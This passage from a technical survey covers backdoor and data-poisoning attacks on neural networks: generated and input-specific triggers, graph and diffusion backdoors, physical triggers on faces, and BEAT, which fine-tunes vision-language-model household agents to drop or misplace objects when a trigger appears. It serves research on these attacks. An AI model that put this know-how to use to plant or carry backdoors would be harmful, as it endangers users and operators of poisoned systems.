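The random placement was also limited, with most experiments using four possible locations. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, c-BaN worked equally well with 8 and 16 locations, but when Salem and colleagues allowed the patch anywhere in the image, both the ASR and the clean accuracy dropped significantly. The mug in *DETOUR* worked almost everywhere, but that attack always used the same object and had one goal per model, whereas c-BaN's patches vary and have to signal many labels.

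BaN and c-BaN normally require the attacker to control training, but an attacker can instead prepare the generator in advance and then only supply data. Salem and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, converted the colour patches these produced to grey, and used them to poison MNIST. Poisoning about 10% of the data was enough to reach an ASR of 100% again.

### How varied the generated triggers are

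Nothing in BaN's loss rewards variety. For a given classifier, let $B(p)$ be the average backdoor loss of patch $p$. Whatever the generator does,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[B(g_\theta(z))\big] \;\ge\; \min_p B(p),$$

so a generator that ignored its random input and always produced the single best patch would do at least as well as a varied one. The result would be a fixed pattern, produced in a roundabout way. For c-BaN, one pattern per label would be enough.

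On MNIST, BaN's triggers looked very similar to each other. Salem and colleagues then added a dropout layer, which randomly sets some values to zero, at the end of the generator. The triggers then looked clearly different and the attack success rate stayed at 100%, although some of the new variety may be the same pattern with different pixels blanked out. On CIFAR-10, the triggers varied without this change. The researchers judged the variety on both datasets from a small number of pictures.

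Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HeteroHBA*, measured how varied the triggers are in attacks on graphs, which are networks of linked items. Each trigger is a new item with links to existing ones. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between the links of each pair of triggers. If two triggers have ten links each and share four, their similarity is 0.4 and the score is 0.6. To keep the triggers varied, the researchers fed random noise into the generator, blocked some possible links at random during training and added a penalty for triggers with similar links. The attack success rate mostly stayed above 90%, but some combinations of settings for these methods lowered it to about 80% on one data set.

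### New samples are not new conditions

An ASR of 100% on freshly drawn triggers shows that the network generalises from the training patches to others from the same source. The patches may still fail after being photographed or compressed, since either can turn them into patterns that the source would almost never produce. In terms of the robustness score $R(\mathcal{D})$, Salem and colleagues averaged over triggers but tested only the condition in which nothing changes.

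They tested three digital changes on CIFAR-10, using Random Backdoor with one target label and c-BaN with all ten. For the first, they added a black border four pixels wide and cropped the image back to its original size at a random position. Only one of the $9\times9 = 81$ possible positions leaves the patch where it was. The ASR was still 89.2% for Random Backdoor and 73.2% for c-BaN. The networks had therefore learned to accept patches well outside the listed places, unlike the networks that failed when a BadNets patch moved by two or three pixels.

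Mirror flips lowered the ASR to 93.4% for Random Backdoor and 88.6% for c-BaN. Mirroring a square of random values produces another one, so a flip can harm Random Backdoor only by moving the patch. The patterns from c-BaN's generator lack this symmetry, which may be why its ASR fell further.

Shrinking the picture to half its width and enlarging it again did the most damage. The ASR fell to 57.4% for one design and 66.5% for the other, and clean accuracy dropped by more than 15 points. If shrinking averages each block of four pixels, it halves the spread of the random values, so the patch loses much of its contrast. Of the three tests, this one is the most like an out-of-focus camera. Salem and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the patches, but they did not test printed patches or JPEG compression.

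They also repeated the tests after including the same changes in training, and the results were similar. This is surprising, because Li and colleagues restored the BadNets patch's effectiveness almost completely this way. The order of the steps could explain the difference, since transforming the pictures before adding the triggers would leave the triggers unchanged.

### Generators trained against a discriminator

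BaN's loss has no term that makes its patches blend in, and random static stands out in a photograph. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, trained a generator whose triggers resemble ordinary data. They worked on graph neural networks, which classify each node (an item in the graph) from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers and the features describe their words. A trigger is a group of up to three invented nodes attached to the node the attacker wants misclassified.

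Earlier trigger generators produced nodes with extreme features, because a classifier learns to associate unusual nodes with the target label more easily than typical ones. These nodes were also easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, and discarded the 3% of nodes that it reconstructed worst. This lowered the ASR of two earlier generators from about 90% to zero. An older attack based its trigger features on the mean and spread of the real data. Its triggers were not removed by the autoencoder, but its ASR was mostly between 30% and 45% even without this defense.

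Zhang and colleagues added a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a node is real. The discriminator and the generator have opposite goals:

$$\min_g \max_D\; \sum_{v\,\text{real}} \log D(v) + \sum_{u\,\text{generated}} \log(1-D(u)).$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by separating real nodes from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by making them harder to separate. Real data contain some outliers, which a generator could imitate. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the discriminator only typical nodes, with reconstruction errors near or below the average.

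On its own, this made the triggers less effective, because the classifier could no longer rely on the triggers being unusual. The researchers compensated with two further changes to the generator's loss. One rewards triggers that make the network represent victim nodes similarly to each other and to nodes of the target class. The other gives more weight to victims on which the attack still fails. The table shows the ASR in per cent, without and then with the outlier check, averaged over three kinds of graph network.

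| Data set | Sampled from the data's mean and spread | Generator without discriminator | Generator with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 45.3 → 44.1 | 91.6 → 0 | 96.7 → 93.9 |
| PubMed | 34.4 → 33.5 | 88.1 → 0 | 92.6 → 91.8 |
| Flickr | 0 → 0 | 88.6 → 0 | 96.4 → 94.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 43.4 → 42.3 | 92.5 → 0 | 95.1 → 92.4 |

The generators in the last two columns differ in more than the discriminator. But when Zhang and colleagues removed only the discriminator from their method, the outlier check eliminated almost all of its triggers too.

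Some graph backdoor attacks use a generator that takes no random input and computes each trigger from the victim node's features. The triggers therefore vary with those features but are not sampled at random. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) uses a generator of this kind.

### How closely a trigger can resemble ordinary data

No trigger can match ordinary data completely and still work. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean inputs outside the target class, and $Q$ the distribution of the same inputs with triggers. For any model,

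$$\text{ASR} - \text{false activation rate} \;\le\; \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of inputs. The inequality holds because the inputs that receive the target label are one such set. If $P$ and $Q$ were identical, the model would give the target label equally often with and without a trigger. For an ASR of 95% and a false activation rate of 1%, the TV between triggered and ordinary inputs must be at least 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

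The trigger nodes that Zhang and colleagues generated look normal one at a time, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* that their features can be predicted unusually well from the nodes around them. A defence based on this alone cut the attack success rate to below 4%.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues dropped the discriminator and matched the data's statistics directly. They worked on graphs with several types of node, such as films, actors and directors. They first rescaled the generated features to have the same mean and spread as the real ones. Very different distributions can share both, so they then applied a second correction that compares the whole distributions. When they left out either step, some or all of the triggers still formed separate clusters. With both, the triggers mixed with the real nodes, and the ASR ranged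 from 83% to 100% across three data sets and three kinds of network. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) instead condenses pieces of the real graph into a set of triggers.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator in an image attack that changes only the labels of training pictures. Because the pictures themselves stay the same, the trigger must be a feature that some of them already have, such as a certain background colour. A generator produces two versions of each picture, one of them "triggered", and a recogniser network learns to tell them apart. The discriminator keeps both versions close to real pictures. The recogniser then scores the real training pictures, and the attacker gives the target label to those that most resemble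 the triggered version. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker uses the generator to add the feature to any picture.

Resembling real data makes this backdoor work, whereas it weakened the trigger in the graphs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Relabelling 1% of the pictures outside the target class gave an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10. When Xu and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a simple limit on the size of the change, the ASR fell to 9%, probably because the generator had found patterns that only the recogniser responded to. The attack is still compatible with the inequality above, because the triggered pictures resemble the relabelled 1% and not pictures in general. Ordinary pictures with the same feature may also receive the target label, although clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

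Xu and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, which Salem and colleagues had left out. The ASR was 100% after compression and at least 98.4% after changes to colour and geometry, even though these lowered clean accuracy to between 78% and 85%. A feature spread over the whole picture may survive such processing better than a small patch of static. However, the generator needs the correct label of each picture it alters, which the researchers supplied in these tests.

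*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) places the trigger in the latent space of Stable Diffusion instead of in the pixels. The latent space is the compressed representation from which the image generator builds its pictures.

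## Triggers computed from each input

BaN and c-BaN produce triggers without seeing the images that will carry them. Other trained generators compute a separate trigger for each input image. These triggers can be harder to see and harder for a defender to recover, but one that fits its image closely may still fail once someone resizes, crops or compresses that image.

### Why one pattern does not suit every image

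A pattern that is hard to see on one image may be obvious on another. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, blended a white square faintly into photographs and found it was still obvious on dark backgrounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Ink*, found that a faint checkerboard stood out in the smooth parts of a picture.

Zhang and colleagues also showed 30 volunteers pairs of images, one clean and one triggered, and asked which was clean. With the checkerboard, the volunteers were wrong on 38% of pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 17% of pairs from CIFAR-10. With triggers fitted to each image, they were wrong on 53% and 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

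Defenders can also test for a fixed trigger, because a single pattern that changes the labels of many different images is probably a trigger. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) aimed to remove this clue by making each trigger work on only one image.

### A trigger that works on only one image

The generator in the Input-Aware attack is an encoder-decoder network. It compresses an image into a smaller representation, then expands that representation into a pattern. A second network computes a mask, which sets where and how strongly the pattern appears. Nguyen and Tran trained the mask network first, froze it, and then trained the generator and the classifier together.

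Write $g(x)$ for the trigger computed from image $x$, and $B(x,g(x))$ for the image with that trigger in it. During training, each image goes through one of three modes, chosen at random. In clean mode, the image is unaltered and keeps its correct label $y$. In attack mode, it carries its own trigger and gets the target label $t$. In cross-trigger mode, it carries a trigger computed from a different image $x'$ but keeps its correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. The loss is

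$$\begin{aligned}L ={}& (1-\rho_b-\rho_c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big] + \rho_b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_w(B(x,g(x))),t)\big]\\ &+ \rho_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_w(B(x,g(x'))),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}\right].\end{aligned}$$

Nguyen and Tran set both $\rho_b$ and $\rho_c$ to 0.1, so about 80% of the images were clean. The last term is a diversity loss, which becomes very large if two different images get nearly the same trigger.

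The cross-trigger and diversity terms depend on each other. If the generator gave every image the same pattern $p$, attack mode would require the label $t$ for $B(x,p)$, while cross-trigger mode would require the label $y$ for the same image. When Nguyen and Tran removed only the diversity loss, the generator did produce the same pattern for every image, and the CIFAR-10 classifier never exceeded 10% accuracy in any mode. When they removed only cross-trigger mode, training succeeded, but the triggers worked on almost any image. With both terms removed, the attack became an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

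The full method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.3% on CIFAR-10, 99.5% on MNIST and 99.8% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Clean accuracy matched that of models trained without a backdoor. With a trigger made for a different image, the classifier gave the correct label for 88.2% of images on CIFAR-10, 95.3% on MNIST and 96.8% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 figure is 6.5 points below clean accuracy, so mismatched triggers still caused some errors. Cross-trigger training covers only patterns from this generator, so other patterns may also activate the backdoor.

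### Fitting an image and surviving changes to it

As with the random patches of Salem and colleagues, an ASR near 100% on new test images does not show whether the trigger still works if an image changes after the trigger is added.

Consider a trigger that the attacker adds to the pixels, giving $x+g(x)$, and let $c$ be a flip, crop, shrink or blur. These operations act on the image and the added pattern separately, so the model receives

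$$c(x+g(x)) = c(x)+c(g(x)).$$

If the attacker had started from the changed image, the triggered image would have been $c(x)+g(c(x))$. The two are equal if $g(c(x))=c(g(x))$, meaning that changing the image changes its trigger in the same way. The altered image then has the correct trigger, so the backdoor should still work. If they differ, a classifier trained to reject mismatched triggers may also reject the altered trigger. Convolutional generators partly satisfy the condition for small shifts because they apply the same filters at every position. The Input-Aware loss does not enforce it for other changes.

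Nguyen and Tran tested smoothing the images and reducing the number of colours. With a single target label on CIFAR-10, light smoothing lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 69.3%, but the ASR stayed above 99%. The ASR could have stayed high partly because the model gave smoothed images the target label whether or not they had a trigger.

The other version of the backdoor avoids this problem. It makes the model label each image as the next class in the list, so the model has to recognise the object as well as the trigger. Under the same smoothing, the attack succeeded on 66.6% of images, while clean accuracy was 68.4%. The trigger therefore kept working on nearly all the images that the model could still recognise.

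The STRIP defence blends the input with various clean images and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. A fixed BadNets patch is more robust to this blending than the Input-Aware trigger. The patch usually keeps its effect, so STRIP can detect it. The Input-Aware trigger stops working because it no longer matches the picture, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image.

### Learning a nearly invisible change

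Input-Aware patterns are visible and look unnatural. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, trained a trigger function and a classifier together while limiting how much any pixel could change. Their trigger function is $T_\xi(x)=x+g_\xi(x)$, where $\xi$ stands for the generator's weights, and the problem is

$$\min_w\;\sum_{(x,y)}\alpha\,\ell(f_w(x),y)+\beta\,\ell\big(f_w(T_{\xi^*(w)}(x)),t\big),$$

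$$\xi^*(w)=\arg\min_\xi\sum_x\ell\big(f_w(T_\xi(x)),t\big),\qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

For any classifier, the second line defines the trigger function that works best on it within the pixel limit $\epsilon$. The first line then defines the classifier that does well on both clean and triggered images.

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the generator after every small change to the classifier. Doan and colleagues instead alternated between updating the two networks, but kept the classifier's training triggers fixed for a whole pass through the data. Switching between the networks more often could make training get stuck. After 50 passes, they froze the generator and trained only the classifier, which needed much longer to reach good accuracy on clean inputs.

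The attack success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and clean accuracy was about the same as for a model trained without the backdoor. When forty people who knew how the attack worked judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine, they were wrong 50.4% of the time, compared with 7.4% for a visible patch.

The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.005. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so after rounding to whole steps no value changes by more than one step. JPEG compression often changes pixels by more than that and could plausibly erase the trigger, but the main paper does not test this. The word "robust" in the full title refers to defences such as STRIP.

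Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, extended the idea so that the attacker can choose any target label when using the backdoor. The generator receives the image and the chosen label $i$, whereas c-BaN's generator receives random numbers and a label. Its training problem is

$$\min_\xi\sum_{x,\,i\neq y}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x+g_\xi(x,i)),i\big)-\beta\,\|g_\xi(x,i)\|_2\Big],\qquad \|g_\xi(x,i)\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

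The term with $\beta$ rewards patterns with a larger total size. Because $\epsilon$ still limits each pixel, the generator has to spread the pattern over the whole image. The limit in Marksman was 0.05, ten times that in LIRA.

With triggers in 10% of the training data, the ASR, averaged over every possible wrong label, was at least 99.7% on all four data sets. Using a different fixed patch for each label gave an ASR of only 48.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Poisoning half the data raised the patches' ASR to at least 95% but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost six points.

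Doan, Lao and Li also froze a trained generator and used it to poison data for new classifiers, some with a different structure. The attack success rate was still at least 99.1%. An attacker could therefore train the generator on one model and attack another by supplying only poisoned data. The main text includes no tests of whether Marksman triggers survive resizing, cropping or compression.

### Hiding a string in each image

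The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* was designed for an attacker who only supplies data. An encoder $E$ hides a short string $s$ in each image, such as the name of the target label, and a decoder $D$ learns to read it back. In outline, the two networks minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(E(x,s),x)+\lambda\,\ell(D(E(x,s)),s)\big],$$

where $d$ measures how different the altered image looks. The string can be the same for every image, but the pixel changes that encode it depend on the picture. The attacker adds these images to the training data under the target label, and the victim trains a classifier on them as usual.

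With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on a set of celebrity faces. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on both. Poisoning 2% was enough for an ASR above 95%.

Li and colleagues then gave each test image a trigger made for a different image. The ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on the face images. They suggest that faces resemble each other enough for a trigger to transfer. This attack doesn't use cross-trigger training, so how specific its triggers are depends on the data.

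The backdoor seems to work even without a natural picture. When the researchers hid the string in images of random noise, the attack success rate was 100% for the ImageNet model and 99.9% for the face model.

The encoder's design comes from StegaStamp, a system for hiding links in physical photographs, but the main paper does not test whether these triggers survive printing, compression, resizing or cropping. The triggers are also "invisible" in a much weaker sense than LIRA's, since the largest change to a pixel on ImageNet was about 83 brightness steps out of 255.

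### Edges as the carrier

Zhang and colleagues designed Poison Ink to survive changes to the image. An edge detector $\mathcal{E}$ finds the outlines in a picture, and the trigger pattern is those outlines filled with a chosen colour $C$:

$$p(x)=\mathcal{E}(x)\otimes C.$$

This choice comes close to meeting the condition $g(c(x))=c(g(x))$ for many changes. Flipping a picture flips its outlines, and shrinking it shrinks them.

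A second network hides the coloured outlines in the picture, and an extractor learns to recover them. Between the two, a layer randomly crops, resizes, flips and rotates the picture, applying each operation half the time. The loss penalises visible changes to the picture and errors in the recovered outlines, so the hiding network has to produce patterns that survive these operations. After training, the attacker keeps only the hiding network.

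Both the outlines and the random layer mattered. Without the random layer, resizing the image lowered the ASR from 99.95% to 43.7%. When Zhang and colleagues hid an unrelated pattern in the image instead of its outlines, the ASR was only 13.4%, even when the image was not changed afterward.

In a comparison of several attacks on unaltered, flipped, shrunken, rotated and cropped ImageNet images, Poison Ink had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97.5% and never fell below 96%. Another method, which hides its trigger in the least significant bits of the pixel values, was about as hard for people to see, but its ASR dropped from 97.3% on unaltered images to less than 1% after rotation or cropping.

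A trigger computed from the image isn't always more robust than a fixed one. On CIFAR-10, a visible, fixed wave pattern had an average ASR of 99.4%, compared with 93.5% for Poison Ink. On ImageNet, the same kind of wave averaged only 75.0%.

These figures come from classifiers trained on randomly transformed triggered images, which requires more control than Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has. Without this training, Poison Ink's ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 83.7% and was 39.8% after shrinking and padding. Even with the training, blurring lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 40.6%. Zhang and colleagues did not test JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine detail. Edges are fine detail too, so success after resizing does not show that the trigger would survive compression.

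### Changing the style of the whole picture

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a photographic style as the trigger. Its method, DFST, makes an ordinary picture look as if it was taken at sunset. The change covers the whole image and depends on what is in it.

They trained the generator as part of a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without needing matching pairs. Generator $G$ turns ordinary pictures $a$ into sunset ones, and generator $F$ turns sunset pictures $b$ into ordinary ones. Two discriminators check that the results look like real members of each collection. A further loss keeps the content of the picture intact by requiring that a translation there and back restores the original:

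$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_a\|F(G(a))-a\|_1+\mathbb{E}_b\|G(F(b))-b\|_1.$$

The attacker then uses $G$ as the trigger generator. Unlike in LIRA, this generator is finished before the attacker poisons the classifier.

A classifier trained on sunset pictures may learn something simpler than the style. One responded to a purplish tint, so an ordinary colour filter could activate the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues corrected this with a process they call detoxification. They found the internal units that reacted most strongly to the trigger and trained another network to produce images that activated those units. They added these images to the training data with their correct labels, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Like cross-trigger mode, detoxification trains the model to ignore patterns that resemble the intended trigger.

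After the initial poisoning, the attack success rate was about 98% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet, but 85% and 92% on two face recognition models. The style change also reduces accuracy in models without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the original classifiers recognised only 55% to 61% of the sunset versions.

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), the longer preprint of the same work, tests the attack on altered traffic-sign images. Shrinking the images by four pixels and padding them lowered the ASR from 99% to 93% on one network and 88% on another. Changes to brightness, saturation and contrast left it at 97% or more. Strong noise lowered it to 95% and 71%. The preprint concludes that no transformation degraded the attack's success, which contradicts these figures. The losses are still small for a trigger that was not specially trained to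 withstand these changes.

### Which changes each attack has faced

The table summarises the tests in the main papers and in the appendices of Input-Aware and DFST. Percentages are attack success rates (ASRs) across the reported data sets and networks. The Poison Ink figures are for classifiers trained on transformed images.

| Attack | Resizing or cropping | Compression | Other changes to the image |
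|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware, one target | Not tested | Not tested | Smoothing, over 99%; fewer colours, 90–99% |
| LIRA | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Marksman | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hidden string | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Poison Ink | 83–98% | Not tested | Flip and rotation, 96–100%; noise, 88–89%; blur, 41–90% |
| DFST | Shrinking, 88–98%; cropping not tested | Not tested | Flip, 98–99%; noise, 71–98%; colour, 97–99% |

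### Compression tests and diffusion models

The missing compression tests matter because people routinely store and send images as compressed files. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) tested three related attacks whose pixel changes also depend on the image. WaNet bends the image slightly, FTrojan adds a faint pattern to its fine and medium detail, and BppAttack reduces the number of colours. All three had a high ASR without compression.

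The researchers compressed all the images, clean and poisoned, before training. With JPEG 2000, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 75.1% for WaNet, 48.3% for BppAttack and 12.4% for FTrojan. With a neural network codec, WaNet's ASR was 77.6% on one classifier but 16.7% on another. In these tests, compression could prevent the backdoor from forming. When the researchers instead removed fine detail from the triggered test images, the ASR also fell substantially. The main experiments included none of the six attacks in the table.

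Fine detail is also a weakness in fixed triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, and JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 lowered its ASR on CIFAR-10 to below 1%. A coarser checkerboard still worked at milder compression settings. The pattern's coarseness may therefore matter more for surviving compression than whether it varies between images.

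Recent work also applies these ideas to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Parasite* (2025) hides triggers in the input images of models that turn one image into another, and reports that the model can recognise them "to some extent". *GoodDiffusion* (2026) proposes learned signatures that differ for each image, but uses them to protect a model owner's copyright.

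A diffusion model can also turn a fixed trigger into varying pixel changes. The latent-space attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* applies the same trigger to every picture partway through denoising. The remaining steps turn the result into pixels, so the pixel changes can depend on the picture.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) moves away from separate triggers altogether. It studies diffusion models that learn a trigger from poisoned pictures and pass it on in the pictures they generate. Such models have difficulty memorising a different trigger for each image, so the method averages a generator's outputs over many images of the target class into one shared pattern. The models also smooth away fine detail. To prepare for this, the generator's loss counts success both before and after a blur $G_\sigma$:

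$$L=L_{\text{atk}}(x+\delta)+\beta\,L_{\text{atk}}(x+G_\sigma*\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger and $*$ applies the blur to it. The first term is the usual attack loss, and the second directly trains the trigger to survive smoothing.

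## Objects and sounds as triggers in the physical world

Most of the triggers described so far need software that edits a picture before the model receives it. An attacker without access to that software can still wear something in front of the camera or play a sound near the microphone. Some researchers have tested such triggers on real photographs and recordings, while others have used only simulated rooms, which leave out much of what a real camera does to a picture.

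### Seven objects on ten faces

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) built what they believe was the first large set of photographs for testing physical triggers. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, posing with seven ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The set has 3,205 photographs, of which 2,670 show a trigger.

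The attack is BadNets with real objects as triggers. The attacker supplies photographs of volunteers wearing the object, all labelled as one target person, and has no control over training. The victim takes a network that already recognises faces, replaces its last layer and retrains only the last two layers. As is routine, the victim also flips, rotates and shifts all the pictures at random during training, which gives the attacker some of the benefit of random transformations.

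The table gives the ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets, when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. The figures are averages over all ten possible target people.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 (98) | 96 (90) | 98 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 94 (99) | 100 (100) |
| Outlined tattoo | 99 (99) | 95 (92) | 99 (90) |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99 (99) | 95 (93) | 99 (90) |
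| White tape | 98 (98) | 81 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 98 (94) | 99 (100) |
| Earrings | 69 (92) | 85 (63) | 58 (89) |

Apart from the earrings, only the white tape on DenseNet had an ASR below 90%. These figures include photographs of the target person, so a model without a backdoor scores 10%. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true of VGG16 but not of the other two networks, where the stickers lowered it by about ten points.

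The researchers then blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them, without changing the training photographs. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, kept a high ASR even when the damage noticeably lowered clean accuracy. For some smaller objects, the ASR fell along with the accuracy. In a small test, they filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting with a different phone, and the ASR on still frames was 95%.

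### Why the earrings worked poorly

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well, so size does not explain the earrings' failure. Wenger and colleagues looked at which parts of each picture most influenced the network and found that it relied on facial features even when the person wore earrings. When they edited the images to move the earrings to the middle of the face and trained new models, the ASR on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the other objects down to the neck lowered the ASR from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

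This failure differs from that of a BadNets patch that moves after training. Here the researchers trained a new model for each position, so the trigger was in the same place during training and testing. The network had trouble learning a trigger in a part of the picture that it mostly ignored. Retraining only the last two layers probably contributed, because the earlier layers had learned to pick out faces and may pass on little information about ears or necks.

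DenseNet is only an apparent exception. Off-face triggers had an ASR of 86% for the earrings, 95% for the bandana and 100% for the sunglasses, but clean accuracy fell to 63%, 64% and 82%. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the network could not use the object and instead associated features of the volunteers' faces with the target label. Those features also appear in photographs without a trigger, and in the earring models the team examined, misclassified clean pictures tended to receive the target label. A high ASR can therefore come partly from false activations, as it did with the very weak pattern in *DETOUR*.

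### How favourable the conditions were

Several things made these attacks easier than a real one. Most of the photographs were well-lit portraits taken from the front. The people in the test photographs had also appeared in the poisoned training photographs, wearing the same objects. The attacks required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed to poison less than 0.01%. When Xue and colleagues photographed worn triggers under harder conditions, the triggers mostly failed when training did not include simulated physical changes.

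Wenger and colleagues answered part of this objection by adding their ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures. The attacker controlled only the volunteers' photographs, put triggers in a quarter of them and chose a public figure as the target. The ASR was between 97% and 100% for the sunglasses, the bandana and the two tattoos, 85% for the stickers and 68% for the tape. In further tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%. The attack therefore does not always require a high share of poisoned data. But the same ten volunteers wore the triggers, so the tests do not show whether a stranger in the same sunglasses would activate the backdoor.

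Some evidence also comes from objects other than faces. The researchers put a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of object, including mugs, shoes and laptops, and photographed them. The attack success rate and the clean accuracy were both around 90% once a tenth of the training pictures were poisoned.

### Objects that resemble the trigger

An everyday object is less distinctive than a pattern of pixels, so similar objects may activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. On models with the bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories had a false activation rate above 50%, and the rates for headbands and hats were among the highest.

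The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The other accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 different pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was because three volunteers happened to wear ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network that glasses alone did not indicate the target label. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

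An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Adding photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations but did not eliminate them. An unusual object causes fewer false activations but attracts more attention.

### A knife seen by a moving agent

The problem becomes harder when the camera moves, because a household robot might see a knife from across the room, then from above, then half hidden behind a bowl. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied this with agents controlled by vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and respond in text. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a record of what has happened so far and the current camera picture, and outputs the next action.

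The attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it as a useful household agent. All the experiments took place in two household simulators. In OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the hidden task was to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In AI2-THOR, the trigger was a vase, and the hidden task was to drop it on the floor.

Zhan and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning on two kinds of recordings. In one, agents completed normal tasks in scenes without the trigger. In the other, an agent worked normally until the trigger came into view, and then a scripted program carried out the hidden task. The scenes, tasks and positions of the trigger object varied widely. Models trained this way learned both behaviours but not precisely when to switch, and they often started the hidden task in trigger-free tests, up to 81% of the time.

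To correct this, the researchers created pairs of pictures. They took the moment when the trigger object first appeared, removed the object from the scene and replayed the same actions. The pictures in each pair had the same history and differed only in whether the object was present. The model should prefer the attacker's action when the object is present and the normal action when it is not. The researchers call this contrastive trigger learning.

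Let $h$ be the instruction and history, $v$ the picture, $a^w$ the preferred action and $a^l$ the other one. Given $h$ and $v$, the model being trained assigns an action $a$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, and a frozen copy from the first stage assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. The difference

$$d(a)=\log\pi_\theta(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

is positive when the second stage has made the action more likely. The loss is

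$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[d(a^w)-d(a^l)]\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|a^w|}\log\pi_\theta(a^w),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $|a^w|$ is the length of the preferred response, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed positive numbers. The first term falls when the model moves probability from the wrong action to the right one, compared with the frozen copy. The second keeps the right action likely, so that the model does not lose what it learned in the first stage.

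The pairing prevents the model from succeeding without using the trigger. Let $r(v)$ be how far training has shifted the model towards the attacker's action on picture $v$. For a picture $v_+$ with the object and its partner $v_-$ without it, the first terms add up to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,r(v_+))-\log\sigma(-\beta\,r(v_-)).$$

If the model shifts equally on both pictures, this sum cannot fall below $2\log 2\approx1.39$, its value at the start of training. The model can lower the sum further only by treating the two pictures differently, and they differ only in the object.

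The table shows the results before and after this second stage, in per cent.

| Model and simulator | Normal tasks completed | ASR | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, OmniGibson | 10 → 18 | 47.6 → 77.9 | 7.0 → 0 |
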